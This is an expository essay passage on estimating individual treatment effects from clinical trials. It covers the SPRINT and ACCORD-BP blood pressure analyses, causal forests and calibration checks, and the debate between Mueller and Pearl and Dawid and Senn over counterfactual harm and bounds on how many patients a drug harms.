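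A drug's effect can also carry over to new trials when predictions of the outcome do not. If a drug added 5 percentage points to the remission rate everywhere, but the rate without it varied for reasons nobody had recorded, models of the outcome would fail in each new trial even though the effect stayed the same. The results on schizophrenia therefore give more reason to doubt answers to "What will happen to me if I do nothing?" than answers to "How much will the drug change that?" Answers to the second question are also harder to test, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug.

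## Who gains from intensive blood pressure treatment?

Researchers can check whether patients with certain traits gain more from a drug than others do, even though they can't check what it did for any one patient. Several teams have tried this using data from two large trials that tested the same blood pressure targets in different kinds of people.

Suppose a 65-year-old Black man has a blood pressure of 140/90 on one blood pressure drug. He used to smoke, takes a statin and doesn't have diabetes. His doctor could aim for a systolic pressure (the first number) below 140, or add drugs and aim for below 120. He wants to know what the lower target would do for someone with his traits.

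### Same targets, different headlines

SPRINT, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial, randomly assigned 9,361 Americans to one of these two targets. The participants were at least 50 years old and at high risk of cardiovascular disease, but none had diabetes. ACCORD-BP, part of a larger trial called Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes, did the same with 4,733 people who had type 2 diabetes.

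*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the main results of two trials, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP. In SPRINT, the lower blood pressure target reduced the risk of the main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular events and deaths, by 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 36 percent. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit was already clear. In ACCORD-BP, the reduction was 12 percent, with an interval from a 27 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase.

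The two trials counted slightly different events, but Basu, Sussman and colleagues (2017) applied the same definitions to both in *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment*. They counted heart attacks, other acute coronary problems, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths as cardiovascular events. Serious adverse events included fainting, very low blood pressure and kidney injury. The table adds up their counts for the two trials.

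| | SPRINT, below 140 | SPRINT, below 120 | ACCORD-BP, below 140 | ACCORD-BP, below 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular events | 6.3% | 4.5% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Serious adverse events | 7.2% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |

In both trials, the lower target spared about 1.8 people in 100 a cardiovascular event. The harms differed much more, at 2.6 extra adverse events per 100 people in SPRINT and 7.1 in ACCORD-BP. (These are raw counts, and the trials followed people for different lengths of time.)

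Researchers have proposed several reasons why the relative benefit was smaller in ACCORD-BP, including how doctors adjusted the drugs and the kinds of patients enrolled. But the gap may be due to chance. If the true relative effect were the same in both trials, a gap at least as wide as the one between 25 and 12 percent would still occur about one time in five.

### One trait at a time

According to Basu and colleagues, the usual comparisons of one trait at a time did not reveal a group in either trial for whom the lower target was clearly better or worse. That could mean everyone benefits about equally, or the comparisons couldn't have detected a difference.

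The best-known warning about false alarms comes from ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths overall. To show how subgroup results can mislead, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin seemed slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra and strongly beneficial for everyone else. Researchers who make 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have a 64 percent chance of at least one.

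Subgroup comparisons also miss real differences. SPRINT's benefit of 1.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. If researchers split the trial in half, the margin is 1.3 points for each half and 1.9 for the difference between them. Suppose the lower target truly spared 2.4 people in 100 in one half and 1.2 in the other. The first half would benefit twice as much as the second, but the difference of 1.2 points would be well within the 1.9-point margin.

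The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a trial therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the difference is half as large as the overall effect. Investigators usually enroll only about as many patients as they need to detect the overall effect.

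### Sorting patients by baseline risk

In 2020 a panel led by the physician David Kent published the PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity). For trials with a clear overall effect, it recommends that researchers combine many traits into one prediction of each patient's baseline risk, divide the patients into a few groups by that risk, and report the treatment's effect in each group. This replaces many comparisons with one, based on the trait most likely to matter. If the lower target prevents a quarter of events at every level of risk, it spares 1 in 100 people whose risk is 4 percent and 5 in 100 people whose risk is 20 percent. If the harms are about the same for both groups, perhaps only the higher-risk group has good reason to accept them.

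Doctors already reason this way. The 2017 American guideline recommended drugs for people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 only if their ten-year cardiovascular risk was at least 10 percent. Risk models also have a practical advantage because researchers can often build them from far more data than any trial provides, as Yadlowsky and colleagues point out.

The approach fails if the people at highest risk aren't the ones who benefit most. Some may be too ill for the treatment to help. Two people may also have the same risk for different reasons, such as smoking in one and high blood pressure in the other, and a drug that lowers blood pressure might help the second more.

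### Predicting the effect itself

Other methods try to predict the benefit directly by estimating the conditional average effect for each combination of traits. The simplest uses two models that predict risk from a patient's traits, one fitted to data from patients on the lower target and the other to data from patients on the standard target. To estimate the asker's benefit, a doctor enters the asker's traits in both models and subtracts the predicted risk on the lower target from the predicted risk on the standard target.

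Each model is built to predict events accurately, not to estimate the difference in risk between the two targets, which is usually much smaller than either risk. If the person asking has true risks of 6 and 4.5 percent under the two targets, and each model is off by up to 1 percentage point, the estimated benefit could be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5 points.

Basu and colleagues instead fitted a single model to 9,069 SPRINT patients, with terms that let the effect of the lower target vary with traits such as age and smoking. They used elastic net, which shrinks these terms toward zero and drops many of them, so that the model is less likely to fit noise. Their worked example is the man asking here, though they also use his cholesterol, kidney function and weight. His predicted five-year risk of a cardiovascular event is 5.37 percent with the standard target and 3.45 percent with the lower one,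 a benefit of 1.92 points. In a second model, his risk of a serious adverse event is 3.45 percent with the standard target and 5.49 percent with the lower one, a harm of 2.04 points. So the lower target would prevent a cardiovascular event in about one in 52 people like him and cause a serious adverse event in about one in 49. The trial is far too small to support estimates to two decimal places.

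The doubly robust method starts with two models but uses what actually happened to correct them. It gives every patient in the trial a score:

Γ = m₁(x) − m₀(x) + W(Y − m₁(x))/e − (1 − W)(Y − m₀(x))/(1 − e).

Here m₁(x) is the predicted risk for someone with traits x on the lower target, and m₀(x) is the predicted risk for the same person on the standard target. W is 1 for patients on the lower target and 0 for the others, and Y is 1 for patients who had an event. The probability of assignment to the lower target, e, is one half in these trials.

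Suppose a patient is assigned to the lower target, and the models predict that his risk is 4.5 percent with that target and 6 percent with the standard one. If he has an event, his score is −1.5 + (100 − 4.5)/0.5, or +189.5 percentage points. If he doesn't, it is −1.5 + (0 − 4.5)/0.5, or −10.5 points. Neither number makes sense as an effect on one person, but if 4.5 percent of such patients have events, their scores average −1.5 points. If the models' predictions are wrong, the second term corrects the error on average, because random assignment sets the chance of getting the lower target at 0.5. Researchers then look for patterns in how the scores vary with patients' traits.

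Causal forests are used to find groups of patients for whom a treatment's effects differ. A causal tree splits patients by one trait at a time, choosing each split to make the treatment's effects in the two resulting groups as different as possible. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) gives an invented example in which a treatment prevents 3 adverse events per 100 women over 65 but causes 2 per 100 men with a systolic pressure below 140. A forest averages the results of thousands of trees, each built from a different random sample of patients.

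Each tree uses half of its sample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effect in each group, a procedure called honest splitting. Using the same patients for both would exaggerate the differences between groups, as in the star-sign analysis, because the tree would choose, among many possible splits, those where chance had made the difference look large.

### Checking an effect that nobody sees

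If the asker chooses the lower target and has no cardiovascular event in five years, that doesn't show the prediction of 1.92 points was right. By the model's estimate, he had about a 95 percent chance of avoiding one anyway, and nobody will see his outcome with the other target.

Researchers can check whether a model's predicted benefits are right on average, which they call calibration for benefit. They group patients by predicted benefit and compare event rates on the two blood pressure targets within each group. If the model predicts an average benefit of 5 percentage points for a group, about 5 fewer people in 100 should have had events on the lower target than on the higher one. Basu and colleagues did this in SPRINT, whose data they had used to build their model, and in ACCORD-BP, a separate trial. For ACCORD-BP, they adjusted the model's overall level of risk but not the effects of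 patients' traits.

| Predicted benefit group | SPRINT: predicted | SPRINT: observed | ACCORD-BP: predicted | ACCORD-BP: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Middle | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Highest | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 |

*Percentage points fewer cardiovascular events with the lower target. Negative numbers mean more events.*

The SPRINT columns match well, but they provide little evidence about whether the effect depends on anything except baseline risk. On the standard target, 3.2, 5.5 and 11.5 percent of people in the three groups had events. If the lower target had prevented 28 percent of events in each group, the benefits would have been 0.9, 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, all within the margins of error of the observed figures.

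ACCORD-BP provides better evidence, because baseline risk can't explain its pattern of benefit. The lowest and highest groups had similar event rates on the standard target, 16.9 and 18.8 percent, but only the highest group clearly benefited from the lower target. The model predicted harm less well than benefit. In all three of its harm groups in ACCORD-BP, the lower target caused at least 2 more adverse events per 100 people than predicted.

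A model could pass this check too by predicting the average benefit for everyone, so researchers also test whether it ranks patients correctly. One measure, the c-for-benefit, pairs each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted benefit. A pair counts as a benefit if only the untreated patient has an event, and as a harm if only the treated patient does. The score is the probability that, of two pairs with different results, the one with the better result also had the higher predicted benefit, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

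### Carrying predictions from one trial to the other

Yadlowsky and colleagues used another measure of ranking. For any rule that ranks patients by priority for treatment, they calculate

TOC(u) = (average effect in the top fraction u) − (average effect in everyone),

where the effect is counted so that a larger number is better. If the top fifth gains 4 points and everyone gains 1.8 on average, TOC(0.2) is 2.2. Averaging this over all values of u gives a single score for the rule, which is zero if the ranking has nothing to do with who benefits.

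They tested five rules in each trial. Two were existing risk calculators, including the pooled cohort equations from the statin example. The other three were a new risk model, a causal forest, and a regression model with terms that let the treatment effect vary between patients. They built the new models on one trial and tested them on the other, so that a model could not score well just by fitting noise. None of the ten scores differed clearly from zero, and the smallest p-value was 0.13.

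This conflicts with the results of Basu and colleagues. Yadlowsky and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind two earlier positive findings, including a 2017 analysis by Basu's group. They concluded that some of the positive results were probably unreliable, because of subtle problems with the methods or the way the researchers had reported them. They don't describe the issues in detail, but I would now put little weight on the 8.1 points in the table.

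The null result doesn't show that everyone benefits equally, because most of the confidence intervals were wide enough to include useful rankings. When the same researchers applied the method to online advertising, with 320,000 people to build the rules and another 320,000 to test them, they found clear differences in who responded to the ads. Targeting people by predicted effect also worked better than targeting by baseline probability for increasing visits to the advertiser's site, but not for gaining customers. The method can find differences when they exist and there is enough data, but no blood pressure trial is that large.

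In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They fitted a causal forest to 10,672 patients from both trials and compared two policies. Using the lower target for everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg reduced the risk of an event over three years by an average of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 9.36 points when it was used for everyone with a predicted benefit above zero. Under the second policy, doctors would need to treat 11 people to prevent one event, instead of 61.

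These figures are hard to believe. In the combined data, 9.3 percent of patients on the standard target had an event, compared with 7.7 percent on the lower one, an overall benefit of 1.6 points. The forest predicted a benefit for 80 percent of patients. If those patients gained 9.36 points on average, the other 20 percent must have lost about 30 points on average for the overall benefit to be only 1.6. The lower target would then have caused a heart attack, stroke or similar event in about 30 of every 100 of them within three years, although only about 8 percent of all the patients had any such event.

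A more likely explanation is that the predictions partly reflected which patients happened to have events. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa took precautions against this, including honest splitting and predicting each patient's benefit from a model fitted to other patients. But in one of their checks, the real differences in effect were about half as large as the forest predicted. They also reported a c-for-benefit of 0.90, which is extremely high. They say the approach needs validation in other data. In a 2025 review, Inoue repeats the 9.36 points as a sign of what the approach could achieve.

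Causal forests have had a similar test in trials of blood sugar control. Edward, Josey and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events*, used data from 10,251 patients in the main ACCORD trial and 1,791 in a trial of US veterans. Neither trial had found that tighter control of blood sugar reduced heart attacks and strokes overall. The researchers fitted a separate forest to each trial, and the two rankings of which traits mattered most were moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

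They then combined the trials and divided the patients into eight groups. In one group, made up of patients who were under 61 and relatively healthy apart from being overweight, tighter control clearly reduced events in both trials, by 3.6 points in ACCORD and 7.6 in the veterans' trial. Neither trial was an independent test of this result, because the researchers had used both to define the groups. The results still raise doubt about sorting patients by baseline risk, because in the combined data tighter control reduced events both in the group with the lowest event rate and in the group with the highest.

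### Seventeen methods and 40,000 stroke patients

A larger test used two trials of aspirin after a stroke, one international with 19,435 patients and one Chinese with 21,106. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) fitted 17 methods to two thirds of the patients in a trial and tested them on the remaining third. They also built models on each trial and tested them on the other. The table gives the c-for-benefit of five methods in the international trial, where the outcome was death or dependency after six months.

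| Method | Patients used to build the model | New patients from the same trial |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for each arm | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Doubly robust, with random forests | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Separate logistic regressions for each arm | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The most flexible methods looked almost perfect on the patients they were trained on but did no better than guessing on new ones. None of the 17 methods passed the researchers' tests, even within a single trial, so differences between populations can't be the main problem. Many of the models predicted patients' outcomes well, so accurate outcome predictions are little evidence that a model estimates treatment effects accurately.

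Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't ready to guide treatment. That seems right for now, but their test is harsher than it looks. They treat scores near 1 as the ideal, but even a model that estimated every conditional average effect exactly could not come close to 1, because chance largely determines which member of a pair has a bad outcome. The effect of aspirin may also vary little with the recorded traits. If so, a model that ranked new patients no better than chance would be correct, and the error would be in the differences it estimated from the original data.

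Their simulations support a milder conclusion. With 20,000 simulated patients whose treatment effects varied, several regression methods recovered the effects accurately when the researchers gave them the right form of equation, while forests did poorly. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* also found, in real data, that standard regression beat a causal forest at identifying which patients with type 2 diabetes would benefit more from one drug than from another. More flexible methods can find more complicated patterns, but in trials of this size they also seem to find more patterns that don't exist.

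### How many people like him?

The person asking would want a figure for people who share as many of his traits as possible. The table shows how SPRINT's margin of error changes as researchers match patients to him on more traits, if each trait halves the number of patients left.

| Traits matched | Patients left | Margin of error for the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,069 | ±0.9 points |
| 1 | 4,535 | ±1.3 points |
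| 3 | 1,134 | ±2.6 points |
| 5 | 283 | ±5.3 points |

With five traits, the margin is about three times the average benefit, and he has many more than five. A closer match can therefore give a worse estimate. Suppose the true benefit among people who share three of his traits is 3 points. The overall figure of 1.8 is then too low by 1.2, but it has little noise, and its typical error is about 1.3 points. The figure from the 1,134 people who match him has no such bias, but its typical error from noise alone is also about 1.3. He would do equally well with either, and with a smaller trial he would do better to ignore his traits. (Even a perfect figure for people who match him would be an average over people who differ in ways that nobody recorded.)

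Matching on fewer traits works only if someone knows which traits change the effect, and the trials have not settled that. Basu and colleagues got importantly different terms in their model from the same patients when they chose the terms by an older method instead of elastic net. Trials are often too small to show how effects vary, so Colnet and colleagues describe ways to combine trial data with ordinary medical records. But doctors chose the treatments recorded there, so the comparison loses the protection of random assignment.

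A compromise is to take a weighted average of the benefit in his group and the benefit in the whole trial. If true benefits typically differ between groups by about 1 point, the best weight for the figure from a group of 1,134 people is about 36 percent. So if the matching patients in SPRINT had a benefit of 5 points, compared with 1.8 for the whole trial, a sensible estimate for him would be 1.8 + 0.36 × (5 − 1.8), or about 3 points. If the group is matched on five traits and has the same 5-point benefit, the weight falls to about 12 percent and his estimate to about 2.2 points. Unless benefits differ much more between the narrower groups, each trait he adds moves his estimate closer to the trial average.

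## A drug with the same average benefit in men and women

The blood pressure trials were too small to give one man a precise figure. A trial with unlimited patients would solve that problem, but it still couldn't show what the treatment would do to him. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the example of a randomized trial in which 10 percent of patients die with a drug and 10 percent die without it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. The trial would have the same result either way, however many people took part.

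Mueller and Pearl think patients would care whether the drug has no effect on survival or kills one patient in ten and saves just as many. Suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it has no effect on survival, everyone would want it. If it kills some patients and saves others, Mueller and Pearl expect people with mild pain to refuse it. But in both cases a patient's chance of dying is 10 percent with or without the drug, so it isn't obvious that anyone should refuse it.

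### What the trial leaves open

Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49 percent of patients survive with the drug and 21 percent without it. The figures are the same for men and women, so the average effect is 28 percentage points in both.

Some patients would survive either way, some only with the drug, some only without it, and the rest would die either way. Let s be the percentage who would survive either way. Everyone who survives with the drug is either one of these or someone the drug saved, and similar reasoning gives the other groups:

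saved by the drug = 49 − s

killed by the drug = 21 − s

die either way = 30 + s.

None of these can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 21. If s is 21, the drug saves 28 percent of patients and kills nobody. If s is 0, the drug saves 49 percent and kills 21 percent. A larger trial would measure the 49 and the 21 more precisely, but it would not show where in that range s falls.

The percentage saved minus the percentage killed is 28 whatever s is, so the trial can measure the average effect exactly. Doctors often turn an average effect into a number needed to treat, here 100/28, or about 3.6 patients for each life saved. Mueller and Pearl point out that this is correct only if the drug never harms anyone. If the drug saves 49 percent of patients, or about one in two, it also kills 21 percent, or about one in five. The statin figures of one in 40 and one in 80 depend on the same assumption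 that the drug harms no one.

### Adding people who chose for themselves

Mueller and Pearl then add a survey of patients who could choose whether to take the drug. Seventy percent of each sex took it. The men's survival rate was 70 percent whether or not they took it. Among the women, 27 percent of those who took it survived, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't.

The survey alone makes the drug look useless for men and very harmful for women. Presumably the women who chose the drug were sicker, and researchers usually distrust survey data because of such differences. But the survey becomes informative when combined with the trial.

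Of 100 men in the survey, 30 avoid the drug, and 21 of them survive. According to the trial, 21 of 100 men would survive if none of them took it. The avoiders account for all 21, so the 70 men who choose the drug would all have died without it. Similarly, 49 of those 70 survive, and only 49 would survive if all 100 men took the drug, so the 30 avoiders would all have died with it. The same subtraction works for the women.

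| Group, out of 100 of each sex | Would survive with the drug | Would survive without it | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 women who choose it | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 30 women who avoid it | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| 70 men who choose it | 49 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 30 men who avoid it | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Each range has narrowed to a single value. The drug saves 28 percent of women and kills none, but it saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent. It must kill some men, because 70 percent of men survive when they choose for themselves, compared with 49 percent when all of them take the drug. The extra 21 in 100 can only be men who survive because they avoid it.

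This reasoning assumes that a person responds to the drug the same way whether they chose it or a trial assigned it to them, which Mueller and Pearl call consistency. The trial and the survey must also draw from the same population. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on such an assumption. Taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect how patients respond, and trials recruit people by strict health criteria.

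The numbers are also at the limit of what is possible. If 71 percent of the men who chose the drug had survived instead of 70 percent, those survivors would make up 49.7 of every 100 men, more than the 49 who survive when everyone takes it, and the two studies would contradict each other. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that the range narrows to a single value only when a patient's choice makes at least one outcome certain, as it does in every row of the table. They also consider a less extreme survey, in which 29 percent of those who choose the drug and 33 percent of those who avoid it survive. The drug then saves between 28 and 40 percent of patients and kills between 0 and 12 percent.

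### Should the men take it?

The statisticians Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided." In their view, a man deciding whether to take the drug needs to know only his chances of survival with and without it. If nothing else is known about him, these are 49 and 21 percent, so he should take it.

The same rule is best for a whole population. The expected number of survivors is the number who would survive if nobody took the drug, plus the conditional average effect for each person who does take it. With the information they have about patients, doctors can maximize this number by treating everyone whose conditional average effect is positive and nobody whose effect is negative. If there isn't enough of the drug, the people with the largest conditional average effects should get it first.

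Dawid and Senn conclude that knowing how many people the drug saves and how many it kills can only make the decision worse. Suppose a doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the chance of benefit must be at least three times the chance of harm. The drug saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21, which is below that ratio, so the doctor withholds it from men. Without it, 21 men in 100 survive instead of 49, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

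Mueller and Pearl don't recommend this rule in their paper. They say that a 21 percent chance of harm is a serious concern for a man and that doctors should know about it. Dawid and Senn adapted the rule from an earlier post by Mueller and Pearl that used a factor of two. That factor would let these men have the drug, since their 49 percent chance of benefit is more than twice their chance of harm. But the 2022 paper *Quantifying Harm* also interprets Mueller and Pearl as giving more weight to harm than to benefit.

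Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient's two potential outcomes exist before treatment. The outcomes would exist only if the present state of the world determined both, and even then nobody would have the information needed to work them out. This objection matters less to the asker, because the argument about survival holds whether or not potential outcomes are real.

Their practical objection is stronger. Combining the trial with the survey requires the same mix of people in both, with the same mix of preferences about the drug, and even trials designed to match often differ. In the TARGET study, some centers compared the painkiller lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two halves had nearly identical protocols, but the patients differed in important ways at the start, and even those on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two halves. Deciding whether to take a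 drug requires a much weaker assumption. As Dawid and Senn point out, a trial's exact figures may not apply to a new patient, but it may still be reasonable to assume that the effect has the same sign.

The survey is still useful. If its figures are right, a man's own inclination is a very strong effect modifier. If a doctor asked each man what he would choose and followed his choice, 70 men in 100 would survive, compared with 49 if everyone took the drug. Mueller and Pearl say that a marker for the men whom the drug would kill could raise survival to 70 percent, which the men in the survey had already reached by choosing for themselves. If women followed their own inclinations, 40 in 100 would survive, compared with 49 if everyone took the drug.

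Dawid and Senn do not object to using a patient's inclination in this way, since it is a trait like any other. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prove more generally that if doctors know what each patient would choose, adding survey data to a trial improves survival exactly when it raises the lowest possible figure for harm. In men the survey raised that figure from 0 to 21 percent. In women it stayed at 0, and the survey only ruled out higher figures.

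So an advisor with this survey should ask the man whether, before he asked for advice, he was inclined to take the drug. Real patients are unlikely to be such good judges of their own bodies, and his answer would be less useful once he had heard the advisor's opinion. But the question takes only a moment, and nobody who sees only the trial would think to ask it.

### Is it worse to be killed by the drug?

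Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish two meanings of harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm when a patient does worse with it than he would have done without it. It causes interventionist harm when people with his relevant known traits do worse with it on average. If doctors know only that their patients are men, giving all of them the drug causes counterfactual harm to 21 in 100 and interventionist harm to none.

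The second meaning may be closer to how medicine works. Two treatments can have the same average results even though some patients would do better on one and some on the other. A doctor who prescribes either meets the usual standard of care, and few people would accuse that doctor of doing harm.

A doctor concerned only with survival minimizes deaths. A doctor who also wants to avoid counterfactual harm has to minimize deaths while limiting how many people the treatment may kill. That limit can't lower the minimum number of deaths and will often raise it, so Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that, in general, more people will die when doctors try to avoid counterfactual harm. Except in extreme cases, patients never find out whether they suffered such harm, so nobody can check directly whether a policy prevented it. Sarvet and Stensrud say they don't promote either approach.

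People can still have reason to care about counterfactual harm. Many think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and a patient may feel the same about a risk he chooses to take. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and can include regret about the option not taken. It argues that statisticians shouldn't tell people what to value. This seems a good defense of a man who would accept a lower chance of survival because he dreads being killed by his medicine, but it is a much weaker defense of a doctor who applies the rule to patients who simply want to live.

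A patient who does care about harm may not need to know exactly how common it is. Suppose he thinks being killed by the drug is w times as bad as dying because he didn't take it. If the drug kills k percent of men, it saves 28 + k percent, and he should take it if

28 + k > w × k, or 28 > (w − 1) × k.

If w is 1, k cancels out and only the average effect matters. The trial shows that k is at most 21, so anyone for whom w is less than about 2.3 should take the drug whatever k is. The survey could matter to someone more averse to harm. If w is 3, a person should take the drug only if k is below 14, and the trial alone doesn't show whether it is. Given the survey results, a woman should take the drug and a man should not, unless he knows that he was inclined to take it.

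*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves a related result about people who judge a treatment partly by what would have happened under the alternatives. If their loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each treatment's outcome, and there are only two treatments, they always rank policies the same way as someone with an ordinary loss that ignores the alternatives. With three or more treatments, the rankings may differ.

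Mueller and Pearl objected to the idea that a rational person could ignore counterfactuals when judging harm. Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the two kinds of analysis lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The disagreement seems to be mostly about cases like that of the men in this example, where the drug kills many and saves even more.

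### Mr. B's three risks

In the drug example, the man at least asked the question that the trial was designed to answer. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, describe a patient, Mr. B, who asks one that a trial isn't designed to answer. He has so far survived a disease without taking a certain drug. The drug is a good painkiller, and he wonders how risky it would be to start taking it. The following invented figures come from a trial and a survey. Half of the patients in the survey had chosen the drug.

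| | Trial: drug | Trial: no drug | Survey: chose the drug | Survey: avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 patients | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |

Tian and Pearl say that neither study's death rate for people on the drug is right for Mr. B. The survey's rate is only 0.2 percent, but people who choose the drug may differ from him, so a statistician would tell him to use the trial's 1.6 percent. Mr. B, though, belongs to the group that avoided the drug and survived, and neither study gave the drug to that group separately.

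The two studies together do put bounds on his risk. Take 2,000 people like those in the survey, half of whom would choose the drug. According to the trial, 32 of them would die if everyone took it. Only 2 of those deaths would be among the 1,000 who choose the drug, so 30 would be among the 1,000 who avoid it. Without the drug, 28 of the avoiders die and 972, including Mr. B, survive. If the same 28 would also die with the drug, it would kill only 2 of the 972, or 0.2 percent. If the drug would save all 28, it would kill 30 of the 972, or 3.1 percent.

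| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many people who choose the drug die? | 0.2% |
| How many people would die if everyone took it? | 1.6% |
| How many people who avoided it and survived would die if they started taking it? | 0.2% to 3.1% |

A worker could answer either of the first two questions correctly without knowing anything about Mr. B. Mr. B is asking the third question, and its answer could be almost twice the trial's figure. If he knew that the drug never prevents a death, he could put his risk at 0.2 percent. That is about what he guessed, but he based his guess on the wrong group.

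Tian and Pearl assume that Mr. B's susceptibility stays the same over time. On that assumption he would continue to survive without the drug, so the whole 0.2 to 3.1 percent is extra risk. If he would accept a 1 percent risk of death to be free of pain, he can't tell from this range whether to take the drug. Researchers could measure the risk by assigning the drug to a random sample of people who have avoided it and survived, and counting the deaths. But no such trial could measure how many men a drug saves and how many it kills.

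The same data can be more informative about the past than about the future. Mr. A took the drug and died, and his family's lawyers want to know whether it killed him. If none of the 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died, and 28 people who avoided it did die. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, which means it certainly killed Mr. A. The usual calculation, which uses only the trial, puts the probability at 12.5 percent, because deaths per 1,000 people were 16 with the drug and 14 without it, an excess of 2 out of 16.

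### How many people does a treatment harm?

Few real cases come with a survey as convenient as these, but traits recorded in a trial can also narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a company testing a change to its website. Half of users click with the old version and half with the new one. The change may affect nobody, or it may put off everyone who used to click and attract everyone who didn't. Kallus narrows this range by calculating the limits separately for each combination of traits and then averaging them.

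In the trial of the 70-year-old woman's drug, 50 percent of patients recovered without the drug and 56 percent with it. From those figures alone, the drug could prevent recovery in anywhere from 0 to 44 percent of patients. Splitting the patients at age 60 narrows the range only slightly, to between 1.5 and 42.5 percent. The drug lowers the recovery rate by 6 percentage points in the older quarter of patients, so it must prevent recovery in at least 1.5 percent of all patients.

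Kallus found something similar in data from a French experiment on job counseling for unemployed people. When the analysis ignored people's traits, it was possible that moving them from standard benefits to counseling harmed nobody, but when it included traits, the lower limit on the share harmed was clearly above zero. The change must therefore have prevented some people from finding a job that they would otherwise have found within six months.

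The lower limit on the share of people harmed comes entirely from groups whose average effect is negative, so an advisor who already recommends against the treatment in those groups learns nothing from it. Kallus shows that if everyone gets the option with the better average result for people with their traits, the lower limit is always zero. The upper limit is usually above zero. To know the exact share of people harmed, researchers would need traits that predict the outcome with certainty under at least one of the options.

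An assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related can also narrow the range. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, suggest that the correlation is often positive, because healthier people tend to do better with or without treatment. If it is, the share of people harmed is at most the share who survive without the drug multiplied by the share who die with it. For Mueller and Pearl's drug, this is 0.21 × 0.51, or about 11 percent, about half the previous limit.

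The assumption is false for the men in the survey, although it sounds mild. Every man who would survive without the drug would die with it, so the correlation is negative. The true figure is 21 percent. A worker who added this assumption to narrow the range would have ruled out the real danger.

Wu and colleagues apply their method to the records of 5,735 patients in intensive care, some of whom had a catheter inserted through the heart into the artery to the lungs. They estimate that the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by 5.5 percentage points and harmed between 7.4 and 29.0 percent of patients, or at most 20.7 percent if the correlation is positive. Doctors chose who got the catheter, so all these figures also depend on the recorded traits accounting for the differences between the patients who got one and those who didn't.

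### A prediction interval for one person

A patient might want a range for the drug's effect on himself rather than the percentage of people it harms. A 95 percent prediction interval for an individual effect is a range that contains the effect for at least 95 percent of people. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, work out how narrow this interval can be when the only evidence is a very large randomized trial. If the recovery rates with and without the treatment are both between 5 and 95 percent, the only interval guaranteed to be valid runs from −1 (harm) to 1 (benefit), which includes every possible effect and so gives the patient no information.

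The interval can be narrower when bad outcomes are rare. The table applies Zhang and Richardson's rules to three earlier examples, treating the percentages as exact.

| Example | Bad outcome without treatment | Bad outcome with treatment | Shortest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Pearl's drug | 79% | 51% | −1 to 1 |
| Lower blood pressure target, 65-year-old man | 5.4% | 3.5% | 0 to 1 |
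| Statin chart for low-risk patients | 3% | 2% | 0 only |

In the statin example, 3 people in 100 have a heart attack without the drug and 2 have one with it. The drug therefore makes no difference to at least 95 people in 100, even if those 5 are all different people. It still prevents one heart attack per 100 people on average, and someone who doesn't mind taking a pill may have good reason to take it. Zhang and Richardson simulated a trial of 50,000 people in which a treatment cured 3 percent and hurt 1 percent. The trial clearly showed a positive average effect of about 2 percentage points, but the prediction interval for an individual contained only zero.

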